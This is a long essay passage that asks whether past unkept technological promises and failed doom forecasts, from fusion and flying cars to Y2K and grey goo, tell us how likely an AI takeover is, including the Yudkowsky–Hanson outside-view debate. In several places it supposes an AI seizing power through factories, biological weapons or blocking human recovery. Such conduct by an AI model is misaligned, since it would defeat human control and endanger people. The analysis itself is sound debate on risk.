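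Smil adds that rapid exponential growth is limited to electronics. Food, materials and energy production have mostly grown by 1 or 2 per cent a year. The best mass-produced batteries of 2022 stored twelve times as much energy per kilogram as those of 1900, a gain of about 2 per cent a year. Such slow growth is a serious problem for fast takeover scenarios such as "AI 2027", which depend on factories and robots as well as software.

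Deployment can be fast, however, even in one of Brooks's own examples. Brooks (2026) recounts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Germany first used the V-2 rocket as a weapon in September 1944 and fired 3,172 of them in the next eight months. Factory owners keep old controllers because they still work and replacing them is expensive. A government at war cares less about that, and an AI trying to seize power wouldn't have to wait for customers either. Still, the Germans made more than a thousand test launches first, and testing takes time even when the need is urgent.

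Brooks gives rough estimates of the delays in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, a post from August 2026. He says a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, software typically takes twenty years or more to spread, and reshaping the world economy takes over fifty. When a reader suggested that these cycles are getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had believed the same about every technology he had mentioned. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't answer the reader. More than a billion people use AI four years after the release of ChatGPT, so it has spread much faster than Brooks's estimate for software, although widespread use is still a long way from reshaping the economy.

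Another sceptic, the novelist Ewan Morrison (2025), applies the record to AI more directly. He begins with the battery-powered "Hummingbird" cabs that appeared in London in 1897 and were scrapped within two years because they were expensive, unreliable and slower than horses. He goes on to Concorde and the Apollo moon rockets, and predicts that AI may follow them. But electric cabs returned to London in 2019, so his first example was a technology that came too early. Many of his other examples, such as asbestos and thalidomide, worked as products until people discovered their harms and banned them. They show that societies can stop a technology, which is reassuring about AI only if somebody does stop it. Morrison also called language models a dead end, but AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

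In *We Have Been Here Before*, Silva claims that fusion, virtual reality and the rule-based "expert systems" of the 1980s followed the same pattern. In Silva's account, experts saw a real success under controlled conditions, predicted a transformation and underestimated how far apart the two were, and the technology ended up as modest but useful infrastructure. The pattern fits expert systems well, and they are the only case Silva argues in detail, but fusion has not become infrastructure of any kind.

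### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does, whereas today's reactors split heavy ones. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva by predicting that somebody would find a way to control the release of fusion energy "within the next two decades", as quoted by the think tank Gateway House. Fusion already worked in the hydrogen bomb, and Bhabha pointed out that known physics did not rule out a controlled version, though he granted that the technical problems were formidable.

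Scientific American counted Bhabha's forecast among the major surprises of the conference. According to Time's *The Atomic Future*, some scientists thought he was highly optimistic, but he insisted that he was being conservative. Modern Power Systems reports that when a journalist at the second conference, in 1958, asked him how long it would take now, he answered "Twenty minus two". Three years had actually passed since the forecast.

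The physics of fusion was sound, but a power station has to keep its fuel extremely hot and dense for long periods, inside a vessel that the escaping neutrons swell and crack. It also has to produce much more energy than it uses. ITER, which 35 countries are building in France, is an experimental reactor that will not generate electricity. Its designers intend to put 50 megawatts of heat into the fuel and get 500 out, but the whole site will draw about 300 megawatts of electricity, mostly to cool and power its magnets. A power station of average efficiency would turn 500 megawatts of heat into 200 of electricity, so a plant like ITER would use about 100 megawatts more electricity than it generated.

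*Dude, Where's My Flying Car?*, the Washington Free Beacon's review of Smil, opens with a fusion announcement from December 2022. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported that a pellet of fuel had released about 3 megajoules after lasers delivered 2 to it, but the lasers had taken roughly 300 from the grid. Rutherford's proton beam experiments in 1933 also used more energy than they released.

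The managers of the ITER fusion project first planned to start the reactor in 2016, then in 2020, then in 2025, and in 2024 they moved the start of research to 2034. The demonstration power station meant to follow it has slipped from the early 2040s to 2054 at the earliest. Smil writes that fusion is always another thirty years away. At the end of 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity, though the American company Helion has contracted to supply Microsoft from 2028.

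Fusion researchers can reasonably say that they never got the money their promises depended on. In 1976 American planners drew up five possible budgets. They expected the larger ones to produce a demonstration reactor between 1990 and 2005 and warned that the smallest might never produce one. Actual spending later fell below the smallest budget. Smil puts the world's total spending on fusion at $60 billion or more over seven decades, which averages less than $1 billion a year. Morrison estimates that investors had put $600 billion into AI companies by 2025. Fusion is therefore good evidence that a hard problem can remain unsolved after decades of work, but we can't infer much from it about what happens when companies spend as much as they now spend on AI.

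### Electricity too cheap to meter

Nuclear fission is the one technology that belongs on both sides' lists. Rutherford was wrong in 1933 to call atomic power moonshine. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, was also wrong when he told science writers in 1954 that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". The historian Thomas Wellock thinks Strauss meant fission, and found no evidence in Strauss's papers for the later claim that he was hinting at secret work on fusion.

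Strauss was more hopeful than many people who knew the subject. Physicists from the wartime bomb project had concluded that nuclear electricity would be highly uneconomical, and the leading American power companies still agreed in the early 1950s. Most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant, and customers have to pay for that even though uranium is a cheap fuel.

Later forecasts gave dates. Around 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission projected a thousand American reactors by 2000. In 1974 General Electric predicted that breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use, would be on the market by 1982 and that power companies would stop burning fossil fuels by 1990. In 2000 the United States had 104 reactors and still got most of its electricity from coal and gas.

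According to Novel Investor's notes, Smil thinks nuclear power fell short of its promise mainly because demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. American electricity generation had doubled in the 1960s, and utilities ordered reactors expecting it to keep doubling, but it grew by less than half in the 1970s and by a third in the 1980s. Costs also rose far above estimates. A public utility in Washington State planned two plants for $2.5 billion in 1975. By 1982 the estimate was $12 billion, and the project ended in what was then the largest municipal bond default in American history. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate.

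American Affairs' *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice*, a review of Smil's book, blames politics and the news media for much of this. It argues that alarming coverage turned the public against nuclear power, and that the government replaced an agency meant to build reactors with one meant to make them safe. France supports this argument up to a point, because a determined government there used the same physics to get about 80 per cent of the country's electricity from reactors. Politics can therefore explain why America built a hundred reactors instead of a thousand, but French households still pay for metered electricity, so it doesn't explain why nuclear power never became nearly free.

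Smil calls fission a "successful failure". It supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity, which would have astonished Rutherford and disappointed Strauss.

### Flying cars and air taxis

Moulton Taylor's Aerocar, a small flying car with detachable wings, first flew in 1949, and American regulators approved it in 1956. Taylor never found enough buyers to mass-produce it, and only a handful exist. It was an expensive aeroplane and a poor car, and the owner needed a pilot's licence.

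More recently, companies promised air taxis, electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry a few passengers across a city. In 2017 the ride-hailing company Uber said it would demonstrate them by 2020 and sell rides by 2023, but it gave up the project at the end of 2020. In 2022 the data firm PitchBook predicted that such services would bring in $1.5 billion in 2025. According to Brooks's January scorecard, they brought in nothing. The German company Volocopter went into receivership, and its rival Lilium went bankrupt twice. The American company Archer cancelled three public demonstrations in 2025, while Joby managed one flight between two places in Dubai, with a pilot on board.

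Batteries are one obstacle, because the best ones in mass production hold about 300 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with about 12,000 for petrol, and a hovering aircraft has to lift its energy supply as well as its passengers. Makers also have to prove to regulators that the aircraft can switch safely from hovering to forward flight. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tried a single-seat model priced at $190,000 needed seven days of training, prescription nausea medication and a second attempt at the test.

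No air taxi was in commercial service in the middle of 2026, according to *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), though Archer had promised paid flights in Abu Dhabi before the end of the year. Brooks adds that promoters have quietly changed the product. A flying car used to be one that could also drive home from the airport, but the new aircraft are electric helicopters that can't move on the ground.

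### Molecular assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986) the engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, machines the size of large molecules that would build things by controlling where chemical reactions happen. Ribosomes do something similar in living cells, where they build proteins from genetic instructions, and Drexler argued that engineers could make more versatile machines out of stiffer materials. In 1995 *Wired* asked several specialists when the first assembler would be built, and Drexler said 2015.

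The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, attacked the idea of assemblers in a magazine article in 2001. He calculated that one assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material. Assemblers would therefore have to build more assemblers, which is why people feared that they might multiply out of control. He then argued that no assembler could work at all. To place an atom exactly, a machine must also control the atoms around it, and there isn't room for that many "fingers" because the fingers are made of atoms too. The atom would also tend to stick to the finger that held it.

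Drexler answered in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. Like an enzyme, an assembler would hold two reactive molecules in the right position and let them react. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the exchange in December 2003. Smalley conceded that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that his machines would work without liquid, using tiny conveyors and positioning devices. Smalley thought this brought back the original problem, because pressing two molecules together does not make them react as intended.

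Smalley first made Newcomb's mistake of treating one design as the only possible one. He later raised a better objection when he asked which reactions a dry assembler would use. Drexler had calculations for some reactions but no working example. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would be able to make, or how accurately, and recommended experiments. Chemists have since built molecular motors and simple machines that join a few molecules in sequence, but nobody has built a general assembler. Brooks lists molecular machines among the fashions that have faded.

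Many stories of fast takeover, including Yudkowsky and Soares's, depend on assemblers because ordinary factories would be too slow. A superintelligence might find the chemistry that Drexler lacked, but only if that chemistry exists, and Drexler and Smalley never agreed on whether it does. A takeover doesn't require assemblers, however. The AI in "AI 2027" uses factories and biological weapons, so Smalley's objections, even if they are right, don't rule out that story.

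### The driverless car

Until recently the driverless car regularly appeared on lists of broken promises. In 2022 Smil put it in the same chapter as the colonization of Mars. The German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a motorway at 90 kilometres an hour in 1987. Thirty years later company executives were promising cars that would need no driver, and Brooks collected twenty of their forecasts. By January 2026 the deadlines for eighteen had passed, and none of those eighteen had come true.

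Driverless cars did eventually arrive. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), Fortune reported that Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week. The company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But that month California barred the cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure.

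The cars that arrived also differ from what the executives had promised, which was a car that people could buy and sleep in on the way to work. Waymo runs taxis in certain cities, and the cars sometimes request guidance from staff in a control room. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. So many cars requested help at once that the staff could not keep up, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions. The company also pays people about $20 a time to close doors that passengers have left open.

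Brooks predicted in 2018 that no taxi service of this general kind would operate before 2032. He admits that Waymo's service "looks and feels like" one and came eight years early, but he doesn't count his forecast as wrong, because people still help the cars, for example by shutting their doors. That help hardly matters to a passenger, but it would matter much more in a takeover, because an AI that needs it can't yet do without people.

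### Doubtful, uneconomic or late

Rao explains in *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism* that Smil divides failed inventions into those that did harm, those that disappointed and those still to come. For a forecast about AI, it is more useful to ask what obstacles these inventions faced, because more money, time or intelligence removes only some of them.

Of these technologies, only the general assembler is in doubt as a physical possibility. Electricity too cheap to meter, supersonic airliners and the family flying car were possible but uneconomic. The driverless car was late, and so is fusion, though a working fusion plant could still be too expensive to run. Air taxis could be late or uneconomic, and nobody will know which until a company tries to run them at a profit.

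Some cases are hard to classify because a technology can be physically possible but so expensive to engineer that it might as well be impossible. Elon Musk proposed the Hyperloop, a train in a near-vacuum tube, in 2013, and London promoters had tried to raise £20 million for much the same thing in 1825. Brooks reports that every company founded to build one has closed, and he says the idea never made technical sense. It is physically possible, but the tube would have to hold a near vacuum for hundreds of kilometres while the steel expanded and shrank with the weather.

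This sorting weakens the argument from unkept promises in one respect. Most of these technologies failed because customers didn't want them at the price, and a takeover wouldn't depend on customers. Lack of demand could still prevent one indirectly, if investors lost patience and stopped paying for more capable AI. But once a system existed that could outwit people and had the goal of doing so, Concorde's commercial failure would give little reason to expect a takeover to fail. Fusion and the assembler are better precedents for the sceptic, because they faced physical obstacles, as an AI would.

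### "Not yet" and "never"

The usual reply to lists of unkept promises is that the technologies may still arrive. In 1843 an English company announced a steam-powered airliner that would carry passengers to India and China, and its publicity showed the machine flying over the pyramids. It never flew, and a list of unkept promises written in 1900 could reasonably have put the aeroplane near the top. Aeroplanes did later arrive, and driverless cars now have too. Lists of unkept promises can therefore go out of date in a way that lists of wrong dismissals cannot.

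Sceptics answer that a prediction with no fixed date can never be proved wrong. If fusion is always thirty years away, no number of missed dates will count against it, and the same is true of the claim that AI will take over some day. Such a claim might be true, but the fact that it hasn't been disproved is no evidence for it.

Each side is partly right, as a small calculation shows. Suppose someone in 1955 gave fusion an 80 per cent chance of arriving within fifty years, spread evenly over the period, and a 20 per cent chance of never arriving. Each decade then had a 16 per cent chance. If fusion has not arrived after forty years, only the last decade's 16 per cent and the 20 per cent for "never" remain, so the chance that it will ever arrive has fallen from 80 per cent to 16 out of 36, or 44 per cent. But all of that 44 per cent falls in the next ten years, so the chance of fusion in the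 coming decade has risen from 16 per cent to 44. Someone who had promised fusion "eventually", with no dates, could not have done this calculation and would have learned nothing from the forty years of waiting.

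## Catastrophes that were predicted and did not happen

Sceptics of an AI takeover also cite predicted catastrophes that never happened. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, recalls that newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned that they could soon become "the monster in control". The writer Andrew Doyle mentions Guy McPherson, an ecology professor who predicted that there would be no humans on Earth by 2026. Doyle worries that such failures make people too quick to dismiss warnings about AI.

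*On AI Doom*, an essay that takes the danger seriously, concedes to sceptics that if every generation had expected the world to end and had good arguments for it, we could reasonably discount the present generation's fears even if they sounded sensible. The same argument applies to unkept promises, which often sounded convincing too.

### What the sceptics infer

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist John Mueller lists eminent people who expected catastrophe. After the Second World War, the historian Arnold Toynbee thought that still greater wars were coming. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Instead, the Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired. Mueller says alarmists then turned to Japan, China and terrorism,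 and were "left with AI" when those threats subsided. He infers that the fear of AI comes more from a lasting habit of alarm than from anything about AI.

If the chance of a nuclear war had been 10 per cent a year since 1979, the world would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding one until 2026. At 1 per cent a year, it would have had about a 62 per cent chance. The absence of a nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against Morgenthau, who was nearly certain there would be one, but very weak evidence against someone who thought it unlikely in any given year and still worth preventing. Mueller acknowledges this difficulty, joking that if we are still here in ten years, people who now give AI a 10 per cent chance of wiping us out will claim to have been "90 percent right".

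In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, Ben Landau-Taylor describes how he thinks popular alarms develop. First, intellectuals describe something that would end civilization if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, using much weaker arguments. Activists and journalists spread this description without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument. He says the error is concluding that a catastrophe will happen soon because it is possible in principle.

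He says we should judge each prediction on its technical merits and accept none that skips a critical step. He doesn't conclude that AI is safe. The history he gives also limits what the pattern can prove. He finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before the end of the First World War, which leaves only about a century of alarms, and two of the largest, over nuclear weapons and global warming, concern dangers that still exist.

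Landau-Taylor complains that careful authors hedge so much that events never prove them wrong, and gives "AI 2027" as an example. Pinker pointed out in late November 2026 that the year in its title was about six weeks away. But "AI 2027" gives 2027 as the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, with median estimates between 2028 and 2032, and in its story the AI kills people in mid-2030. It is too early to call this a failed alarm, but the dates are definite enough that events could prove it wrong.

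The science writer Philip Ball wrote *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026) in response to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a young researcher at Anthropic. Coxon said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Ball says such claims are nothing new, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). But the age of a warning is weak evidence against it when the machine it describes does not exist yet.

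Ball's main inference doesn't depend on failed alarms. He thinks the AI industry has persuaded the public that only the people who build the technology can judge it, and he says the real counter-argument is to this framing, not to the probabilities. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he adds that Hubinger's figure seems "plucked out of thin air". This is a fair demand for reasons, but it doesn't show whether the figure is too high or too low.

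### The ignition of the atmosphere

In July 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. That year Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Such an explosion makes the surrounding air hotter than the centre of the sun, which is hot enough for atomic nuclei in the air to fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the next layer of air enough for its nuclei to fuse too, the reaction would spread around the world.

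Konopinski calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Fusion could spread through the air only if it released energy faster than the hot air radiated it away, and he found that the losses were greater at every temperature. In a 1946 report with Teller and Cloyd Marvin, he acknowledged that the margin shrank to a factor of about 1.6 at extreme temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could reach them. In a 1991 interview quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, Bethe said Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible".

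Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. An interviewer later reported that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of disaster had been above three in a million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects that no meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. It also notes that the 1946 report admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way and called for further work. That caution was sensible, given that in 1954 an American hydrogen bomb released about two and a half times the energy its designers expected because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react.

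Teller's question about whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere is a better example of an alarm dismissed for good reason than of a failed prediction, since the physicists answered it before they tested a bomb. Konopinski could compare two quantities using known physics. Nobody can do the same for an AI takeover, because there is no agreed measure of how capable an AI must be to defeat its makers, or of how likely it is to try. Without such a calculation, people who warn of a takeover also lack a firm basis for the probabilities they give.

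### The year 2000 fault

Programmers once saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. A bank's computer might then miscalculate a century of interest. Companies and governments spent years finding and rewriting the faulty code, and the US Commerce Department estimated the American cost at about $100 billion. Very little went wrong when 2000 arrived.

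Some faults got through the repairs. A computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. The underlying fault was therefore real, and the repairs must have prevented many more errors. But Italy and Russia prepared much less and also had few serious problems. The comparison is imperfect, because they depended less on computers than the United States did and could use software that American companies had already repaired. Still, it suggests that the forecasts of failing power grids and empty shops were exaggerated.

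The Guardian included the Y2K bug in its list of predictions that proved wrong, but it belongs there only if we mean the larger forecasts of disaster. The programmers who fixed the bug also had advantages that AI researchers lack. They knew the date and the cause, and they could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI would seize power if it could.

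### Grey goo

Drexler calculated how fast his molecular assemblers could multiply if each took a thousand seconds to build a copy. After 36 doublings, in ten hours, one assembler would become 68 billion. In less than two days they would weigh more than the Earth, though he added that they would run out of chemicals long before then. The danger would come from a machine that could feed on ordinary matter, such as plants and soil. He called this danger "grey goo", though he said the machines need not be grey or gooey.

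Aeon's *Techno-pipe dreams* compares the late-1990s fear of grey goo to today's fear of superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky is a direct link between the two. According to The Guardian, he once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That failed prediction is a fair reason to doubt his judgment about dates. Landau-Taylor says that he now refuses to give dates for superintelligence.

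Yudkowsky was wrong because nobody has built an assembler, so we still don't know whether one could escape control and multiply. A sceptic who relies on this case has to expect that superintelligence won't arrive either, which was easier to believe before AI systems began solving famous problems in mathematics.

### Alarms that people acted on

Believers reply that some disasters failed to happen because somebody gave a warning. This is partly true of the Y2K bug. It is also true of pollution, although Landau-Taylor uses that example to argue the opposite. He says that industry was "perfectly able to solve" its pollution problems, but also that most wealthy countries made companies install the remedies in the 1970s. Mueller approves of a New York Times editorial which held that human society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". If so, somebody has to persuade society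 to decide. Morgenthau's mistake was to think that nothing could be done. People who consider a takeover inevitable can learn from that mistake, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk.

This reply doesn't hold for every alarm. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* notes that the New Republic announced an age of famine in 1964, and that writers in the early 1970s thought the Earth could not sustain four billion people. It now has eight billion. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, but plant breeders had begun developing the new varieties of wheat in the 1940s, so they were not responding to him. Believers need to show in each case that the warning made the difference. If they assume it did whenever a disaster fails to happen, no outcome would count against them.

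### A record that only survivors can keep

A Wall Street Journal column carried by To Vima notes that humanity has so far survived the atom bomb, genetic engineering and its own pollution. But nobody could have written the column if humanity had not survived, so this evidence is subject to observer selection, a distortion that arises when only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

Suppose there are 2,000 planets, on each of which people invent ten technologies that alarmists say will kill everyone. On 1,000 planets the alarmists are always wrong. On the other 1,000, each invention has a one in five chance of killing everyone, so people survive all ten on only about 107 planets, and the other 893 have no historians. Historians on both kinds of planet will find the same record of ten alarms and no extinctions.

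Suppose she initially thought her planet was equally likely to be safe or dangerous. She might reason that surviving safe planets outnumber surviving dangerous ones by 1,000 to 107, so hers is about 90 per cent likely to be safe. Or she might reason that she could never have found any other record, so finding this one is no evidence either way, and stay at 50 per cent. Philosophers disagree about which is right. Observer selection weakens the record as evidence of safety only if the second argument is right, and even the first leaves about a one in ten chance that her planet is dangerous.

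Sceptics can reasonably reply that most failed alarms were about much less than extinction. A famine in the 1970s, a collapse of the banks in 2000 or even a third world war would almost certainly have left survivors to record it, so observer selection can't explain why we have no memory of these events. It also doesn't apply to takeovers that leave people alive under an AI's control. The failed forecasts of famine and collapse are therefore good evidence that alarmists tend to be overconfident, but weaker evidence about how likely extinction is, because they concern other dangers.

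### Right about the weapon

Some alarms were right about the technology, including Szilard's 1939 warning of atomic bombs. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization. Mueller quotes this warning when discussing chemical weapons, which armies hardly used in the Second World War, but the longer passage in Palladium shows that Baldwin was talking about aircraft. Bombers later destroyed much of London, Dresden and Tokyo, and anyone who dismissed Baldwin as an alarmist would have been badly unprepared.

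But civilization survived, and sceptics can say that Baldwin was wrong about what matters most. By Landau-Taylor's estimate, the war killed about 7 per cent of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which soldiers fought with pikes and muskets. Within about ten years, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had more people than before the war. Szilard's later alarm was less accurate than his first. In 1950 he drew attention to bombs containing cobalt, whose fallout would stay lethal for years, and many people feared that a war would kill all life on Earth. Nobody built such a bomb, and Landau-Taylor argues that the weather would have spread the fallout too unevenly to cover the globe.

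This answer is directly relevant to AI takeover, but all these cases involve weapons that people controlled. The inhabitants of Hiroshima could rebuild because the war had ended and nobody was trying to stop them, whereas an AI that had taken control against human wishes might well prevent a recovery.

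## The view that no past case is close enough

Some people on both sides of the debate think AI is too different from aeroplanes, reactors and bombers for any of them to show how likely a takeover is. Yudkowsky, who expects a takeover, has argued this since 2005. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think governments should give no weight to numerical forecasts of AI extinction, made a similar case in 2024.

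### The exchange of October 2005

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson discussed Kahneman and Lovallo's curriculum example on a mailing list for futurists. Yudkowsky had written that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to permit an outside view. He thought an outside view needs cases produced by nearly the same process, like rolls of the same die.

Hanson proposed comparing AI with other events that people predicted while saying that nothing like them had ever happened. AI belongs in this class because people claim it is unique. Someone could collect these predictions, work out what share came true and how long they took, and use the result as a rough estimate for AI.

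Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, answered that Hanson had picked this class with a good idea of what he would find in it. He asked why Hanson shouldn't instead use all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody keeps a list of "unprecedented" predictions, so anyone counting them would have to decide which ones belonged, and would tend to remember successes or failures depending on their thesis. The curriculum team had no such freedom, because the right comparison was obviously with other teams writing curricula.

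In his reply, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) quoted the paper's warning that people normally treat important problems as unique even when they could find similar ones. He added that the inside view is "so often bad" that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

Hanson is right that feeling that a project is unique proves little, since people feel that way about ordinary projects too. Yudkowsky objects to how the list of past cases is made. A researcher could partly address this by choosing her sources before looking at the outcomes, for example by taking every relevant prediction that one magazine printed over twenty years. But she still would not know whether AI resembles the other things the magazine wrote about.

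### Three classes and three forecasts

Five years later, Yudkowsky (2010) complained in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* that people were using the outside view to end arguments about AI. He compared three reference classes to show how easily they could do it.

A user of the forum Less Wrong called taw classed self-improving AI with beliefs in the "coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and said that none of those beliefs had ever come true. That success rate of zero depends on who is in the class. The rate is zero if the class contains only prophets of the apocalypse, but adding anyone who expected steam engines to change how most people lived would raise it.

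Hanson preferred to compare AI with the few occasions when growth suddenly accelerated, which he described in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). During two million years of hunting and gathering, the human population doubled about every quarter of a million years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, about 250 times as fast. Since the Industrial Revolution, the world economy has sped up to doubling about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as the farming rate. Hanson concluded that after another jump of similar size, the economy would double in a week to a month, but his own figures give three weeks to three months. Yudkowsky quotes a different version of the estimate, one to two weeks.

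Hanson thought the most likely cause of such a jump was a machine that could do most human mental work, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. He wrote that we would be fools to expect all patterns to continue, but also foolish to ignore the ones we see.

Hanson's reference class of earlier economic transitions gives reason to expect very fast change, but not a takeover. He expected the whole economy to speed up, and thought that robots well integrated into it would be unlikely to exterminate us, just as we don't expect short people to murder the tall in their sleep. In a later passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he infers from those transitions that the next will last about a decade, which he thinks is plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal problems with an AI's goals.

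However, the earlier transitions don't reliably give us a decade. In 2008 Hanson calculated that if the next one were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs. It might then grow a millionfold in two more years. If the next transition were like the farming revolution, the change would be even more sudden. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* also objects that it is unclear what rule of inference lets him extend the trend at all. It asks whether a single 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction. We would answer that by working out what the blast and fallout would do, and a graph of past bomb sizes would be little help.

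Yudkowsky's own reference class consisted of great changes in how optimisation, the process that produces well-designed things, happens. It had two earlier cases, the origin of life and the moment when human designers began to do what only evolution had done before. Both times, anyone who had predicted that things would go on much as before would have looked "pathetically overconservative".

He offered this class to show what is wrong with reference class tennis. If one AI improves itself and races ahead of everyone, people will say it was like the origin of life. If the whole economy accelerates, they will say it was like farming, and if nothing happens, they will compare the idea to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. Each player can defend a class beforehand, but nobody can tell which class was right until they see what happens.

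### Many draws from one barrel

Good experiments support the outside view. In one that Yudkowsky describes, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average, so detailed planning made people more optimistic but no faster.

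Yudkowsky compares predicting from past cases to drawing balls from a barrel. Someone who has drawn many similar balls can predict the next one without knowing how the balls got there. This works for shopping and homework because each new case is about as similar to the old cases as they are to each other, and has much the same causes. Brains, farms and factories differ greatly from one another, and self-improving AI differs from all of them. He concludes that the experiments on shoppers and students give us no reason to trust Hanson's extrapolation, or to stop listening to other arguments once we have heard it.

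Suppose a thousand balls from one barrel have all been red. The next ball from that barrel is almost certain to be red too. But if there is only an even chance that the next ball comes from that barrel, and we know nothing about the other barrel, we should put the chance of red at about 75 per cent. Another million red balls from the first barrel would not raise it above that, because our remaining doubt is about which barrel we are drawing from. With no record at all, we would have guessed 50 per cent, so a reference class can be useful even when we doubt that it applies.

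Hanson objected in the comments that it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the discussion, since he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments. He also thought that outside and inside views differ only by degree. An outside view relies on surface features that are widely known to be useful, while an inside view relies on concepts about a thing's inner workings and on longer chains of inference. Hanson thought the concepts should be judged by how well grounded they are. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to end discussion, but said he had done so in one post. Yudkowsky suggested listing the past events without labels such as "growth transition" and asking how much we can learn from them about AI. He thought we would then learn very little from farming.

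The commenters soon started playing reference class tennis again, about aliens. One thought earlier meetings between human societies were the obvious guide to a meeting with aliens. Another replied that such meetings had become more peaceful as technology advanced, so it was just as easy to predict extremely peaceful aliens.

Yudkowsky's alternative, which he calls the weak inside view, is to reason about causes and draw only vague conclusions. For example, he predicts that some AI will eventually improve itself very rapidly, but he does not say when. This avoids false precision, but extrapolating a simple trend can work better. In an exchange about *The Weak Inside View* (2008), a critic pointed to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. He argued that companies had failed when they relied on their own reasoning to plan for faster or slower progress,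 while people who just looked at the graph had succeeded. Yudkowsky answered that he did not know a systematic way to resolve such a disagreement. Moore's law is a favourable case for Hanson, though, because each new generation of chips is much like the ones before it.

### What people mean by "outside view"

Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of "AI 2027", once recommended using the outside view much more, but *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) explains why he changed his mind. He had heard people use the term for at least eight things, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, and feeling that an idea is too much like science fiction. He guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class, yet all of them benefited from the good reputation that reference classes had gained in experiments.

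Kokotajlo asked people to name the method they were using. They could call a large set of closely similar cases a reference class, but they should call a few loosely similar ones an analogy. By this standard, the Bayesian Investor's "nothing ever happens" is mostly a feeling about strange claims, and Hanson's two or three growth transitions are an analogy. He thinks each of these methods has its uses, including the distrust of weirdness.

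One reader replied in a critical review that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", and nobody proposes to ban those. The reader thought it would be enough to ask people what they meant. In the reader's experience, invoking the ban had tended to harm the conversation. Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. Another reader kept the two terms for a simpler distinction, between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms, without assuming that either is more scientific. That seems the most useful way to keep them, because it doesn't let anyone win an argument just by naming the kind of view they have taken.

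### No reference class for extinction

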